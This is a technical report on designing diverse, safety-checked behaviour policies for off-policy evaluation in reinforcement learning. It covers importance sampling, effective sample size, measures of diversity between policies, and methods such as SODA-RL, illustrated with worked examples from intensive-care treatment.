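# Finding diverse, safety-checked behaviour policies for off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning

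## Background: evaluating a policy with data from other policies

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using data collected under other decision rules. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. People use it where trying out a new rule is expensive or dangerous, as in medicine, advertising, and music or film recommendation. The quality of the estimate depends heavily on which rules collected the data. If a hospital has always treated a condition in the same way, its records are of little use for evaluating other treatments, however many patients they cover. One remedy is to collect data under several different rules. But each of those rules affects real patients or customers during collection, so somebody has to check it beforehand, and the only data for that check come from rules already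 in use.

### States, actions and returns

The treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care is a convenient running example. *Identifying Distinct, Effective Treatments for Acute Hypotension with SODA-RL* (Futoma, Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2020) uses the records of 10,142 stays at a Boston hospital and divides each stay into hours. The *state* is what the record shows about the patient in a given hour, here 89 numbers including age and blood chemistry. The *action* is the treatment in that hour, which combines one of four levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), giving 20 possible actions. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, here 1 if the mean arterial pressure is above 65 mmHg and less as the pressure drops below that.

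A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. The habits of a ward's doctors form a policy, since in the same state some will give fluids and others a drug. A *trajectory* τ is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one complete run. Its *return* R(τ) is the sum of the rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. The value of a policy, V(π), is its expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probability.

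This report uses four terms for policies. A *behaviour policy* is one that runs and collects data (called a "logging policy" in recommender-systems research). A *target policy* is one whose value somebody wants to estimate from such data. The *baseline policy* is the one already in use, and a *candidate policy* is a new one that has not yet passed a safety test.

### Reweighting the record

If the target policy π had treated the patients, the average of their returns would estimate its value. The patients on record had treatment under a behaviour policy b instead, so the plain average estimates V(b). Precup, Sutton and Singh dealt with this mismatch by importance sampling, an older statistical technique, in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2000); the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits them with its first use for this purpose. Write p_π(τ) for the probability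 of a trajectory under π. Then

$$V(\pi)=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)R(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_b(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}\,R(\tau).$$

The second step only multiplies and divides by the same quantity, but it turns the sum into an average over trajectories that come from b, which are the ones the hospital has. The ratio is also easier to compute than it looks. The probability of a trajectory is a product: the chance of the starting state, the chance of each action given the state, and the chance of each reward and next state given the state and the action. A patient's body responds to a dose in the same way whichever policy chose the dose, so everything except the action probabilities cancels. What remains is the *importance weight*

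$$w(\tau)=\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{b(a_t|s_t)},$$

and the estimate from n trajectories is the average of the weighted returns, (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ. Nobody needs a model of the patient.

In an invented example with a single decision, the doctors give fluids to 80% of patients in some state and a vasopressor to the other 20%. The target policy would give fluids to 40% and the vasopressor to 60%. Among 100 patients on record, 80 had fluids, of whom 40 recovered, and 20 had the vasopressor, of whom 14 recovered. With a reward of 1 for recovery, the doctors' policy has an average reward of 54/100 = 0.54. A fluids patient has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and a vasopressor patient has weight 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the estimate for the target policy is (40 × 0.5 + 14 × 3)/100 = 0.62. Calculating directly from the two recovery rates gives the same value, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62.

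The recorded split happened to be exactly 80 to 20. If it had been 90 to 10 by chance, with the same recovery rates (45 of 90 and 7 of 10), the estimate would have dropped to (45 × 0.5 + 7 × 3)/100 = 0.435, which is far too low. Precup and colleagues describe a variant, weighted importance sampling, that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Here the sum is 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 3 = 75, so the estimate becomes 43.5/75 = 0.58. This variant is biased in small samples, but the bias vanishes as data accumulate, and it is often more stable in practice.

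Hospital records don't include the probabilities with which doctors choose each action, so an analyst has to estimate b from the recorded actions, as Futoma and colleagues did by counting how often doctors took each action in the 100 most similar states. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found, in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, that estimating b often makes importance sampling more accurate, even when the true probabilities are known, provided that the estimate comes from the same data as the returns. In the unlucky sample, dividing by the observed frequencies, 0.9 and 0.1, gives weights of 0.44 and 6 and brings the estimate back to 0.62, because the weights now correct for the split that occurred rather than the expected one.

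### Coverage and effective sample size

All this fails if the behaviour policy never takes some action that the target policy may take. *Coverage* rules this out. Precup and colleagues imposed a strong form of it, in which the behaviour policy gives every action a non-zero probability in every state. To evaluate one particular target policy, the behaviour policy only has to sometimes take the actions that target may take. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from this that evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one, since evaluation needs data only along the target's own path.

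Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) show in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that, when there is one decision and coverage fails, the plain estimate omits exactly the reward that the target policy would have earned from the missing actions. If the doctors in the invented case had never used the vasopressor, the estimate would settle at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 instead of the true value of 0.62, no matter how many patients were in the data.

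Coverage is a yes-or-no condition, and a behaviour policy can satisfy it while telling an analyst almost nothing. If the target's favourite action occurs once in a thousand cases, a handful of patients with enormous weights decide the estimate. The usual gauge of this is the *effective sample size* (ESS), which *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) gives as

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

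If all weights are equal the ESS is n, and the more unequal they are the lower it falls. Futoma and colleagues explain it with a set of 1,000 trajectories whose ESS is 5: the estimate is then about as good as one from five trajectories collected under the target policy itself. (The denominator in their printed formula lacks the square. Taken literally, the expression reduces to the sum of the weights, which has an expected value of n for any target policy under full coverage and so measures nothing.)

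For the 100 invented patients, split 80 to 20, the ESS falls as the target policy moves away from what the doctors do:

| Target's probability of vasopressor | Weight, fluids patient | Weight, vasopressor patient | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (same as the doctors) | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.125 | 4.5 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The ESS is a rough guide because it ignores the rewards. With the third row's numbers, the variance formula of Douglas and colleagues shows that the plain estimator is about as precise as an average over 24 patients treated under the target policy, not 50. A similar large-sample calculation for weighted importance sampling gives about 53. Still, the ESS detects problems that other checks miss. In the simulations in *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020), significance tests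 alone produced too many false discoveries among policies far from the logging policy, and the remedy was to discard any policy whose ESS was too small a fraction of n.

The ESS is a much smaller share of the data in real records than in the invented ones, partly because the weights multiply from step to step. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested a learned policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a non-zero weight. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. The ESS can't exceed the number of non-zero weights, so it is if anything lower than these counts. The patients who remained also had unusually short stays, of 3.7 four-hour intervals against an average of 13. Even short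 sequences seem to allow a very small ESS. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a preprint, studied Korean stroke patients with only two decisions each and six possible treatments, and the ESS was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, fewer than a hundred.

Reweighting also assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In the sepsis data, one estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, including the physicians' own. Gottesman and colleagues trace this to selection: the only patients who match such a policy are those whom doctors left untreated, and they were less ill to begin with. Rhee found a related problem with a different kind of estimator, which fits a model of future reward. An apparent improvement of 0.0101 over the physicians (p = 0.0002) shrank to 0.0025 (p = 0.291) after Rhee removed the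 part of the reward that the patients' initial condition predicted.

Much of this difficulty goes away when the people who will use the data also choose the behaviour policies. They then know the action probabilities exactly, and they know that nothing outside the recorded state affected the choice of action. Douglas and colleagues assume this setting. This is a strong reason to design behaviour policies rather than rely on existing ones, but the designer is then responsible for what those policies do.

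### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers use "safe" to mean at least three different conditions on a policy, and a policy can easily meet one and violate another.

Work on policy improvement usually treats a policy as safe if its expected return meets a chosen minimum. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user sets this minimum and an accepted risk δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum with probability at most δ. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) adopts the same idea, with the return of the starting policy or the previous one as a natural minimum, and stresses that it applies to whole policies, not to single states or actions. Because expected return is an average, a policy that helps most patients slightly but harms a few gravely can still meet the minimum. So can a policy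 whose harm is not counted in the reward. For example, a reward based on blood pressure omits most side effects of the drugs.

Another approach measures harm separately from reward. The designer defines a cost for each step, say 1 for every hour on a dangerously high dose, and counts a policy as safe if its expected total cost stays within a limit. This protects only against the harms the designer included, and again only on average. A limit of two hours per patient permits a policy that gives 60 such hours to one patient in thirty and none to the rest. The limit also doesn't guarantee any benefit, since a policy that never gives the drug has a cost of zero and so counts as safe.

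Futoma and colleagues instead require that their policies take no action that is rare in past practice. If the estimated probability that doctors choose an action in a given state is ε or less (they tried 1%, 3% and 5%), the policy's probability of taking it is set to zero and the other probabilities are scaled up to fill the gap. They reason that clinicians mostly choose sensibly, so an action clinicians avoid is probably one to avoid, and that the data cannot show what such an action would do. Of the three conditions, only this one applies to individual actions. It does not estimate how good the policy is, and Futoma and colleagues acknowledge that it does not ensure quality. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) likewise criticises methods that only restrict actions to those in the data because they "lack guarantees". At all three thresholds, the condition allows a bad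 habit shared by a tenth of doctors. It also allows a harmful sequence of treatments that are each common, but excludes a better treatment that few doctors have tried.

The sepsis study shows how much the choice of condition can matter. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm chose minimal treatment, for which it had almost no data. A ban on rare actions would rule out that policy, but a minimum estimated return might well not, since one estimator on the same data favoured treating nobody.

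### The cycle

Cohen and colleagues describe the search for safe and varied behaviour policies as a cycle that starts with trajectories from the baseline policy. A learning algorithm uses some of these trajectories to generate several candidate policies. The safety test uses the remaining trajectories, which the algorithm has not seen. OPE estimates each candidate's value with a confidence bound, and the candidate passes if the bound is above the floor. The candidates that pass then run as behaviour policies and collect new trajectories, each labelled with the policy that produced it so that its importance weight can be computed later. If no candidate passes, the current policies run again. The new trajectories are added to the old ones, and the pooled data are used to evaluate the next candidates or any other target policy.

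OPE is therefore both the purpose of collecting the data and a test that a policy must pass before it may collect any. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* also treats OPE as a natural check before deployment. The dependence is circular because a candidate can pass only if earlier behaviour policies collected data precise enough to test it.

Data from a single behaviour policy give precise estimates only for similar policies, which skews the next round of tests towards those policies, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Data from a diverse set of behaviour policies spread the precision more evenly over the policies that someone may later want to evaluate.

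## Measuring how different two policies are

Choosing a diverse set of behaviour policies requires a measure of how different two policies are, but researchers have not agreed on one. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) noted the lack of a consistent definition, and later papers have added new ones. Comparing the policies' internal parameters doesn't help much, because two neural networks can have quite different parameters and still behave alike, as Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019) point out in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*. Researchers instead compare the actions policies choose, the trajectories they produce, or the states they visit. These measures were mostly built to find varied solutions to a task, and may not also identify policies whose data are useful for off-policy evaluation.

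### Actions

Futoma and colleagues compare the action probabilities of two policies in the same state. The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is Σ p ln(p/q). It changes if p and q swap places, so they average the two directions, and then average over the batch B of recorded states:

$$D(\pi_i,\pi_j)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\left[\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i(s)\,\|\,\pi_j(s))+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_j(s)\,\|\,\pi_i(s))\right].$$

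For the invented ward, where doctors give fluids to 80% of patients and the target policy gives them to 40%, this comes to 0.36. The score of a larger collection is the average over its pairs. The calculation is attractive for hospitals because it needs only the two policies and a log of states, and nobody has to run or simulate anything. *Diverse Exploration via Conjugate Policies for Policy Gradient Methods* (Cohen, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar measure. It sums the KL divergence over pairs because a larger sum is associated with a less noisy gradient estimate during learning. The noise in that estimate is a different quantity from the error of OPE.

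The KL divergence is infinite if one policy sometimes takes an action that the other never takes. It therefore cannot rank deterministic policies by how much they differ, because it is infinite for any two that disagree in even one recorded state. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, avoids this because it never exceeds 1 (it is 0.4 for the ward). Both measures also depend on which policy produced the logged states. Two new policies may differ sharply in states that the old policy often reached but that they would rarely reach.

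*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder case for action-based measures. In a simulated football game, one player stands idle far from the attack. If that player's actions become random, an action-based measure gives a large difference, although the team plays exactly as before. The problem also appeared in training. In a corner-kick scenario, sets of four policies trained with an action-based measure contained 1.7 distinct passing strategies on average, compared with 3.0 for sets trained with a measure based on distances between states. Each average comes from only three training runs, and Fu, Du and colleagues proposed the state-based measure themselves.

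### Trajectories

Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, compare where two policies take the system. They start both from the same state, simulate H steps with a model learned from the log, and average the distance between the two states at each time step:

$$D(T_i,T_j)=\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert s_{i,t}-s_{j,t}\rVert .$$

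The average over all pairs is a poor score for a set, because training can settle on an outlier: all the policies but one maximise reward, and the last one supplies the distance. Suppose three of four policies are identical and the fourth is 10 units away. The average over the six pairs is 5, which beats a set whose members are all 4 units apart. Najib and colleagues therefore use the smallest distance between any two policies, which is 0 for the first set and 4 for the second. (Their printed average divides by K! for K policies. The number of ordered pairs is K(K−1), which agrees with K! only for two or three policies.)

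Matching states by time step can make similar policies look far apart. If one policy alternates between a low and a high dose, and another does the same but starts high, the two are as far apart as possible at every step, although patients get each dose equally often. Even two independent runs of the same random policy are usually some distance apart. The distance also depends on the quality of the learned model and the scale of the state variables, so someone has to decide how many units of blood pressure count as much as one unit of lactate. Futoma and colleagues set such weights by hand for their 89 variables when they looked for similar patient states.

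Masood and Doshi-Velez handle randomness by comparing whole distributions of trajectories. Their measure, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), starts from a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two trajectories are. They stack the states and actions of the first N steps into one long vector, and the Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical vectors and nearly 0 for distant ones. If τ and τ′ are independent runs of one policy, and υ and υ′ of another, then

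$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(\tau,\tau')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(\tau,\upsilon)]+\mathbb{E}[k(\upsilon,\upsilon')].$$

The discrepancy is zero if trajectories from the two policies resemble each other as much as trajectories from the same policy do. A new policy's score is its discrepancy from the most similar policy already found, which deals with the outlier problem. The designer can also stack only states or only actions, depending on which differences matter.

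The weak point is the width of the kernel. Once two deterministic policies produce trajectories many widths apart, the squared discrepancy is about 2 however much further apart they go. Stacking more steps makes this more likely, because distances grow with the length of the vector. The measure also requires sample trajectories from each policy, which nobody has before the policies run. For logged data, Masood and Doshi-Velez list the probability that each policy gives to each recorded trajectory and compare the lists. This works without a simulator, but two policies that differ only in situations missing from the log get identical lists. (If k is still the Gaussian kernel, the printed formula also measures similarity, and so needs a minus sign to reward difference.)

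Fu and colleagues drew routes through a 5 × 5 grid to test the measures against intuition. Two routes zigzag near the diagonal and a third follows the edge. Most people would call the two diagonal routes the more similar pair. KL divergence is infinite for both pairs, and another action-based measure gives 1/2 for the two diagonal routes but only 1/8 for a diagonal route and the edge route. The earth mover's distance, which pairs up the states on two routes to minimise the total distance between partners, matches intuition, giving 5.7 for the two diagonal routes and 11.3 for a diagonal route and the edge route.

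### Visits

A third approach disregards the order of events and counts how often each state and action occur. Write d(s,a) for the share of recorded steps in which the state was s and the action a. Cohen and colleagues measured the variety of their collected data by the joint entropy

$$H=-\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\ln d(s,a),$$

which is highest when all pairs of state and action are equally common. It needs only the data, so it is easy to report after collection, but it describes the pooled data and not the policies. A single policy that acts at random can score as high as any set. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same complaint about entropy in general: more randomness does not guarantee meaningful diversity. The football experiments contain an example with a related entropy, over states only. In a counter-attack scenario, four policies trained from different random starts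 had a higher entropy (0.039) than four from one version of Fu and colleagues' method (0.031), but only 1.7 distinct strategies against 3.0.

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, compare policies by what they encounter on average. Each pair of state and action has a list of features φ(s,a), for instance the positions and speeds of a simulated robot's joints. The expected features of a policy are

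$$\psi_\pi=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a),$$

where d_π(s,a) is the share of time π spends in state s taking action a. With discounting, the usual name for ψ is *successor features*. For a set of policies they maximise half the sum, over policies, of the squared distance from ψ to its nearest neighbour. A second version of the objective stops rewarding distance beyond a chosen value ℓ₀, so that policies do not drift apart for no purpose. An earlier paper from the same group, *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021), instead tried to make the successor features of different policies less correlated.

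What counts as a difference depends on the features. If every pair of state and action has its own 0-or-1 feature, ψ is the full table of visit frequencies. Two routes that share no states are then equally far apart, whether they run side by side or through opposite corners. Fu and colleagues object to such measures for this reason. If the features are coarser, policies with the same feature averages count as identical, even if they behave differently in other ways. Some methods leave the choice to the user. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies a descriptor of behaviour, and the method penalises each pair of policies more as their descriptors get closer and as both policies get better.

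A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A doctor makes a single decision, choosing a dose of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units. Policy A gives dose 0 with probability 0.80, and policy B gives dose 1 with probability 0.80. Both give each of their other four doses with probability 0.05. Policy C gives dose 0 with probability 0.40, dose 4 with probability 0.45, and each of the other three with probability 0.05.

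| Pair | Symmetric KL | Distance in ψ, one feature per dose | Distance in ψ, feature = size of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.08 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| B and C | 1.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.58 | 0.57 | 1.60 |

The last column reverses the order of the other two, even though the second and third numerical columns use the same measure and differ only in the features.

### Whole sets

All the scores so far compare policies in pairs. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) scores the set as a whole. It describes each policy by the actions the policy takes in a sample of states, puts the similarity of every two policies into a matrix K, and uses the determinant of K as the score. Geometrically, the determinant is a squared volume, and it shrinks to zero if one policy duplicates another.

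The paper's example has two decisions, each with the options −1, 0 and 1, and five optimal policies. As points in a plane, these are the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and its centre. Their pairwise distances sum to 19.3. Replacing the centre with a second copy of one corner raises the sum to 20.5, so a method that maximises average distance selects the set with the duplicate. (The rival set printed in the paper has only four members, and this is the natural way to complete it.) With a Gaussian similarity of width 1, the determinant falls from 0.54 to 0. More generally, a population can collapse into a few tight clusters and still have a large average distance, as long as the clusters are far apart.

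The determinant is zero whenever a set contains a duplicate, so four excellent policies plus one copy score the same as five copies of one policy. It also cannot be used to compare sets of different sizes, because adding a policy never raises it. For example, the four corners alone score 0.93, and adding the centre lowers the score to 0.54, even though the centre is unlike any of them. The idle football player distorts the determinant as well, because the policies are described by their actions.

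### What off-policy evaluation needs

For OPE by importance sampling there is a more direct quantity. The importance weight w has an average of 1 under the behaviour policy, so everything depends on its spread. Writing p for the target policy's distribution over trajectories and q for that of the data,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]=\sum_\tau\frac{p(\tau)^2}{q(\tau)}=1+\sum_\tau\frac{(p(\tau)-q(\tau))^2}{q(\tau)}=1+\chi^2(p\,\|\,q).$$

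The last term is the chi-squared divergence. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) lists this divergence and a limit on the ratio of the two distributions as common ways to state coverage. With many trajectories, the effective sample size is about n divided by this second moment. A value of 1 is ideal, and a value of 10 reduces the effective sample size to about a tenth of n.

For the dose policies, the second moment between A and B is 13.0 in both directions. Between B and C, it is 12.9 for evaluating B from C's data and 7.4 for evaluating C from B's. Between A and C, it is 4.4 for evaluating C from A's data and 1.8 for evaluating A from C's. This ranks the pairs in the same order as symmetric KL, but not in the same order as the difference in dose. The two directions can differ a lot, which no symmetric measure can show. With 1,000 patients, C's data give an effective sample size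 of about 570 for evaluating A, while A's data give only 227 for evaluating C.

Jensen's inequality explains the agreement with KL. The second moment is at least exp(KL(p‖q)), so a target far from the data in KL always takes a lot of data to evaluate. But a target close to the data in KL can also take a lot of data. If a target takes some action with probability 0.01 and the behaviour policy takes it with probability one in a million, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but the second moment is about 101.

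Suppose the idle footballer chooses between two actions that have no effect, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in the data and 0.5 each under the target policy. Each step multiplies the second moment of the importance weight by 2.8, and ten steps multiply it by about 27,000. For plain importance sampling, the large difference given by the action-based measure is therefore appropriate. An analyst who knows that the actions have no effect can leave them out of the weight, and should then leave them out of the diversity measure too.

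These comparisons are all between a target and the data. The diversity of a set of behaviour policies is their distance from one another, and it can be large even when a target is poorly covered. For example, one policy might favour dose 0 and another dose 4, again with probability 0.80 for the favoured dose and 0.05 for every other dose. If we pool equal amounts of data from both and weight each patient by the target's probability divided by the average probability under the two policies, the weights for a target that favours dose 2 have a second moment of 12.9. If the same number of patients is split equally among five policies, one favouring each dose, the second moment drops to 3.25. Average symmetric KL between policies is 2.08 for both sets, so it does not distinguish them. The average difference in mean dose is 3.0 for the pair and 1.5 for the five, so it ranks the pair higher even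 though the five cover this target better.

In this one-decision case, a single policy that picks doses uniformly at random does exactly as well as the five, despite having no diversity between policies. The results differ when treatment lasts five hours and each policy keeps its favourite dose, choosing it with probability 0.80 each hour. If the target is one of the five policies, the average in the denominator is at least a fifth of the target's own probability, so neither the weights nor their second moment can exceed 5. With the uniformly random policy, the second moment is 3.25⁵, or 363. The joint entropy (with the hour as the state) is still the same under both schemes, because each dose makes up a fifth of the records in every hour. The smaller second moment seems to me the best argument for running several distinct policies instead of one random one, but it holds only for targets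 that resemble a member of the set. If the target favours dose 0 in the first hour and dose 4 in the second, the two-hour second moment is 24 with the five policies and 10.6 with the random one.

In 2018, Cohen and colleagues proved a more general limit for the case where each weight uses only the policy that produced the trajectory. Splitting the trajectories equally among several behaviour policies then gives the same variance, averaged over a collection of candidates, as the expected result of choosing one of those behaviour policies at random and using it for every trajectory. Diversity therefore makes precision more even across the candidates without raising it overall.

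Estimators that assume more about the problem need a different kind of coverage. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) requires data only in the feature directions relevant to the target, and measures this by

$$C(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left[\phi^\top A^{-1}\phi\right],\qquad A=\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\left[\phi\phi^\top\right],$$

where μ is the behaviour policy, d^π and d^μ are the visit frequencies, and lower values are better. Apply this to the dose example with the assumption that the reward is a straight-line function of the dose (features 1 and dose). For the target that favours dose 2, C is 1.14 with the two extreme policies and 1.25 with all five. The extreme pair, so poor for importance sampling, is now better, because two distant points fix a straight line well. So distance between features is a sensible guide if the straight line is true. If dose 2 happens to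 be far better than both extremes, the estimate will be wrong, and the pair's data contain few patients who could reveal it.

Even in this linear setting, the right notion of coverage has remained unclear, according to Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposes one that accounts for how features change from step to step. Experiments provide little evidence about diversity itself. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) mixed data from a target policy with data from a policy designed to be very different from it, and most methods for choosing among OPE models got worse as the target's share fell. This supports aiming for coverage, but the good data came from the target itself, not from a varied set of other policies.

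A designer who expects to use importance sampling would therefore do better to list the likely target policies and compute the second moment for each. Diversity between behaviour policies is mainly useful as a substitute when the targets are unknown. For a single decision, computing the second moment requires only the action probabilities and a sample of states, with no rewards. For longer sequences, the designer also needs to know which states the behaviour policies will reach, and must get this from a model or earlier data.

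## Searching for different policies within safe limits

A search that rewards policies only for being different will eventually find harmful ones, because actions no sensible person would take also differ from normal practice. Researchers therefore restrict the search. Futoma and colleagues limit the individual actions a policy may take, Najib and colleagues limit actions or the states they lead to, and Cohen and colleagues limit the policy's overall distance from one already in use. None of these three methods includes a statistical test of a policy's value before the policy runs.

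### Masking rare actions in hospital records

Futoma and colleagues built SODA-RL (Safely Optimized, Diverse, and Accurate Reinforcement Learning) in 2020 to show clinicians several plausible ways of treating low blood pressure, since hospital records often can't establish which is best. Its policies had not been used to treat patients, and the intended next step was a review of patient charts and perhaps a trial. Designers of behaviour policies would also want a set of distinct policies drawn from existing practice.

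The input is the first 72 hours of each of the 10,142 intensive-care stays. The researchers used 6,000 stays for training and 1,000 for choosing settings, and held out 3,142 for evaluation. They first estimated the clinicians' policy b from the 100 most similar recorded states, as described earlier. They then trained four neural networks together, one for each policy, to minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\pi_i,b)-\lambda D(\Pi).$$

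Here ℓ is a policy's distance from the clinicians, D is the average symmetric KL divergence between the policies in the set Π, and λ is the weight on diversity. The printed objective has the opposite sign on the diversity term, which would reward identical policies and contradicts the explanation in the text. The mask described earlier also bars each policy from actions with an estimated probability of ε or less.

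This objective does not include the reward. Futoma and colleagues tried to maximise the estimated value directly but had difficulty with the optimisation, so they used closeness to the clinicians as a stand-in for quality. They estimated each policy's value only afterwards, using a form of weighted importance sampling on the held-out stays, and discarded any policy with an effective sample size (ESS) below 50.

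To find out which parts of the method matter, they removed them one at a time. These are some of the results with ε = 0.03, where a high diversity weight means λ = 0.4 and the closeness term, if present, is symmetric KL:

| Mask | Diversity weight | Closeness term | Policies kept, of 4 | Estimated value | ESS | KL between policies | Unseen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | Yes | 3 | 35.43 | 222 | 2.05 | 0 |
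| Yes | Low | Yes | 4 | 36.70 | 283 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Yes | High | No | 4 | 35.86 | 311 | 3.27 | 0 |
| No | High | Yes | 2 | 41.74 | 235 | 2.90 | 29,230 |
| No | None | Yes | 0 | – | – | – | – |

The clinicians' average return on the held-out stays was 37.90. The last column shows how often a policy gave more than 1% probability to an action that the mask would have removed.

The mask had the clearest effect. Futoma and colleagues tried seven combinations of the other settings, each with and without the mask. An effective sample size of 50 was reached by 22 of 28 policies with the mask and 2 of 28 without it.

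Those two policies look good by the usual criteria. Their estimated value is above the clinicians', and their average ESS of 235 is within the range of the masked sets in the table, 222 to 311. But such figures can mislead, and a high ESS can't replace a mask, at least with weighted importance sampling. Suppose the doctors in the invented ward give fluids to everyone, while the target policy gives fluids to 40% of patients and a vasopressor to 60%. Every recorded patient then has a weight of 0.4/1 = 0.4, and because the weights are equal, the ESS is the full 100. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which cancels the 0.4, so it returns 0.5, the recovery rate with fluids. This estimate ignores the effect of the vasopressor, which most patients would get under the target policy. The average weight does reveal the problem, because it should be close to 1 and is only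 0.4.

The low-weight row shows the opposite failure. All four policies survived, but the divergence between them rounded to 0.00, so the search had in effect found the same policy four times.

The closeness term is harder to judge. Without it, the policies were more diverse and had a somewhat higher average ESS, although the ESS varied so much between policies (standard deviation 181) that the difference may mean little. They were also more than twice as far from the clinicians, and often confidently recommended treatments that clinicians seldom chose. That is a drawback if the policies are suggestions for doctors, but seems less of one if they are used as behaviour policies, as long as each passes a proper safety test.

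The three policies in the first row differed in recognisable ways. In one patient's state, where the mask allowed 14 of the 20 actions, the first policy strongly favoured a low dose of vasopressor without fluids. The second favoured a medium dose without fluids, and the third spread its probability over several other treatments.

With ε = 0.03, the mask limits the importance weight of any single action to 1/0.03, or about 33, so coverage holds as far as the estimate of b is right. But weights multiply from hour to hour, and after two hours the limit is about 1,100. The estimate of b is also rough. If the 100 neighbours are independent and doctors use an action in 1% of such cases, the action still has a probability of about 0.02 of appearing at least four times and so surviving the mask. That is small for one action, but the mask is applied to about 20 actions in every patient-hour. It will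 also remove an action with a true rate of 6% about 14% of the time.

The neighbours may not be very similar either. Every state has 100 nearest neighbours, however far away they are, and a sequence of common treatments can leave a patient in a condition that few recorded patients were in. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), a related method, fits a behaviour policy to recorded transitions that never visit an unsafe state, but warns that the result "does not strictly guarantee safety during rollouts". The fitted policy can still give some probability to actions outside the safe data. A mask would remove such actions where the estimate of past practice is good, but it doesn't control where a series of permitted actions leads.

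### Searching inside a learned simulator

Najib and colleagues, at Siemens, had industrial plants in mind, where actions are usually continuous adjustments and there is no short list to mask. Their 2024 method starts from a log of the plant's operation. They fit one model to predict the next state and another to predict the reward, and use the two as a simulator. K policies then start from recorded states, act in the simulator for H steps, and adjust their parameters to maximise

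$$\text{average simulated reward}-\alpha_s\,(\text{safety penalty})+\alpha_d\,(\text{diversity}),$$

where diversity is the smallest distance between the trajectories of any two policies. All K policies then run on the real plant. Their records join the log, and the process starts again with a refitted simulator. The first policy is exempt from the diversity term, so there is always one that aims only at reward and safety.

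The paper offers three forms of safety limit. The simplest penalises departures from the logged policy's actions, with a weight that balances the penalty against reward. Najib and colleagues consider this a poor fit for safety-critical uses, since a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any departure.

Their second form is a *soft constraint*, which leaves the policy free inside a zone and penalises it outside. For each state, they fit a normal distribution to the logged actions, with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ for each of the d components of the action. An action a gets the score

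$$g(a)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(a_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}\right),$$

which is 1 at the mean and approaches 0 far away. The penalty is max(c − g, 0) for a chosen threshold c. If c is 0.5 and the action has one component, the policy can move about 1.2 standard deviations in either direction without penalty.

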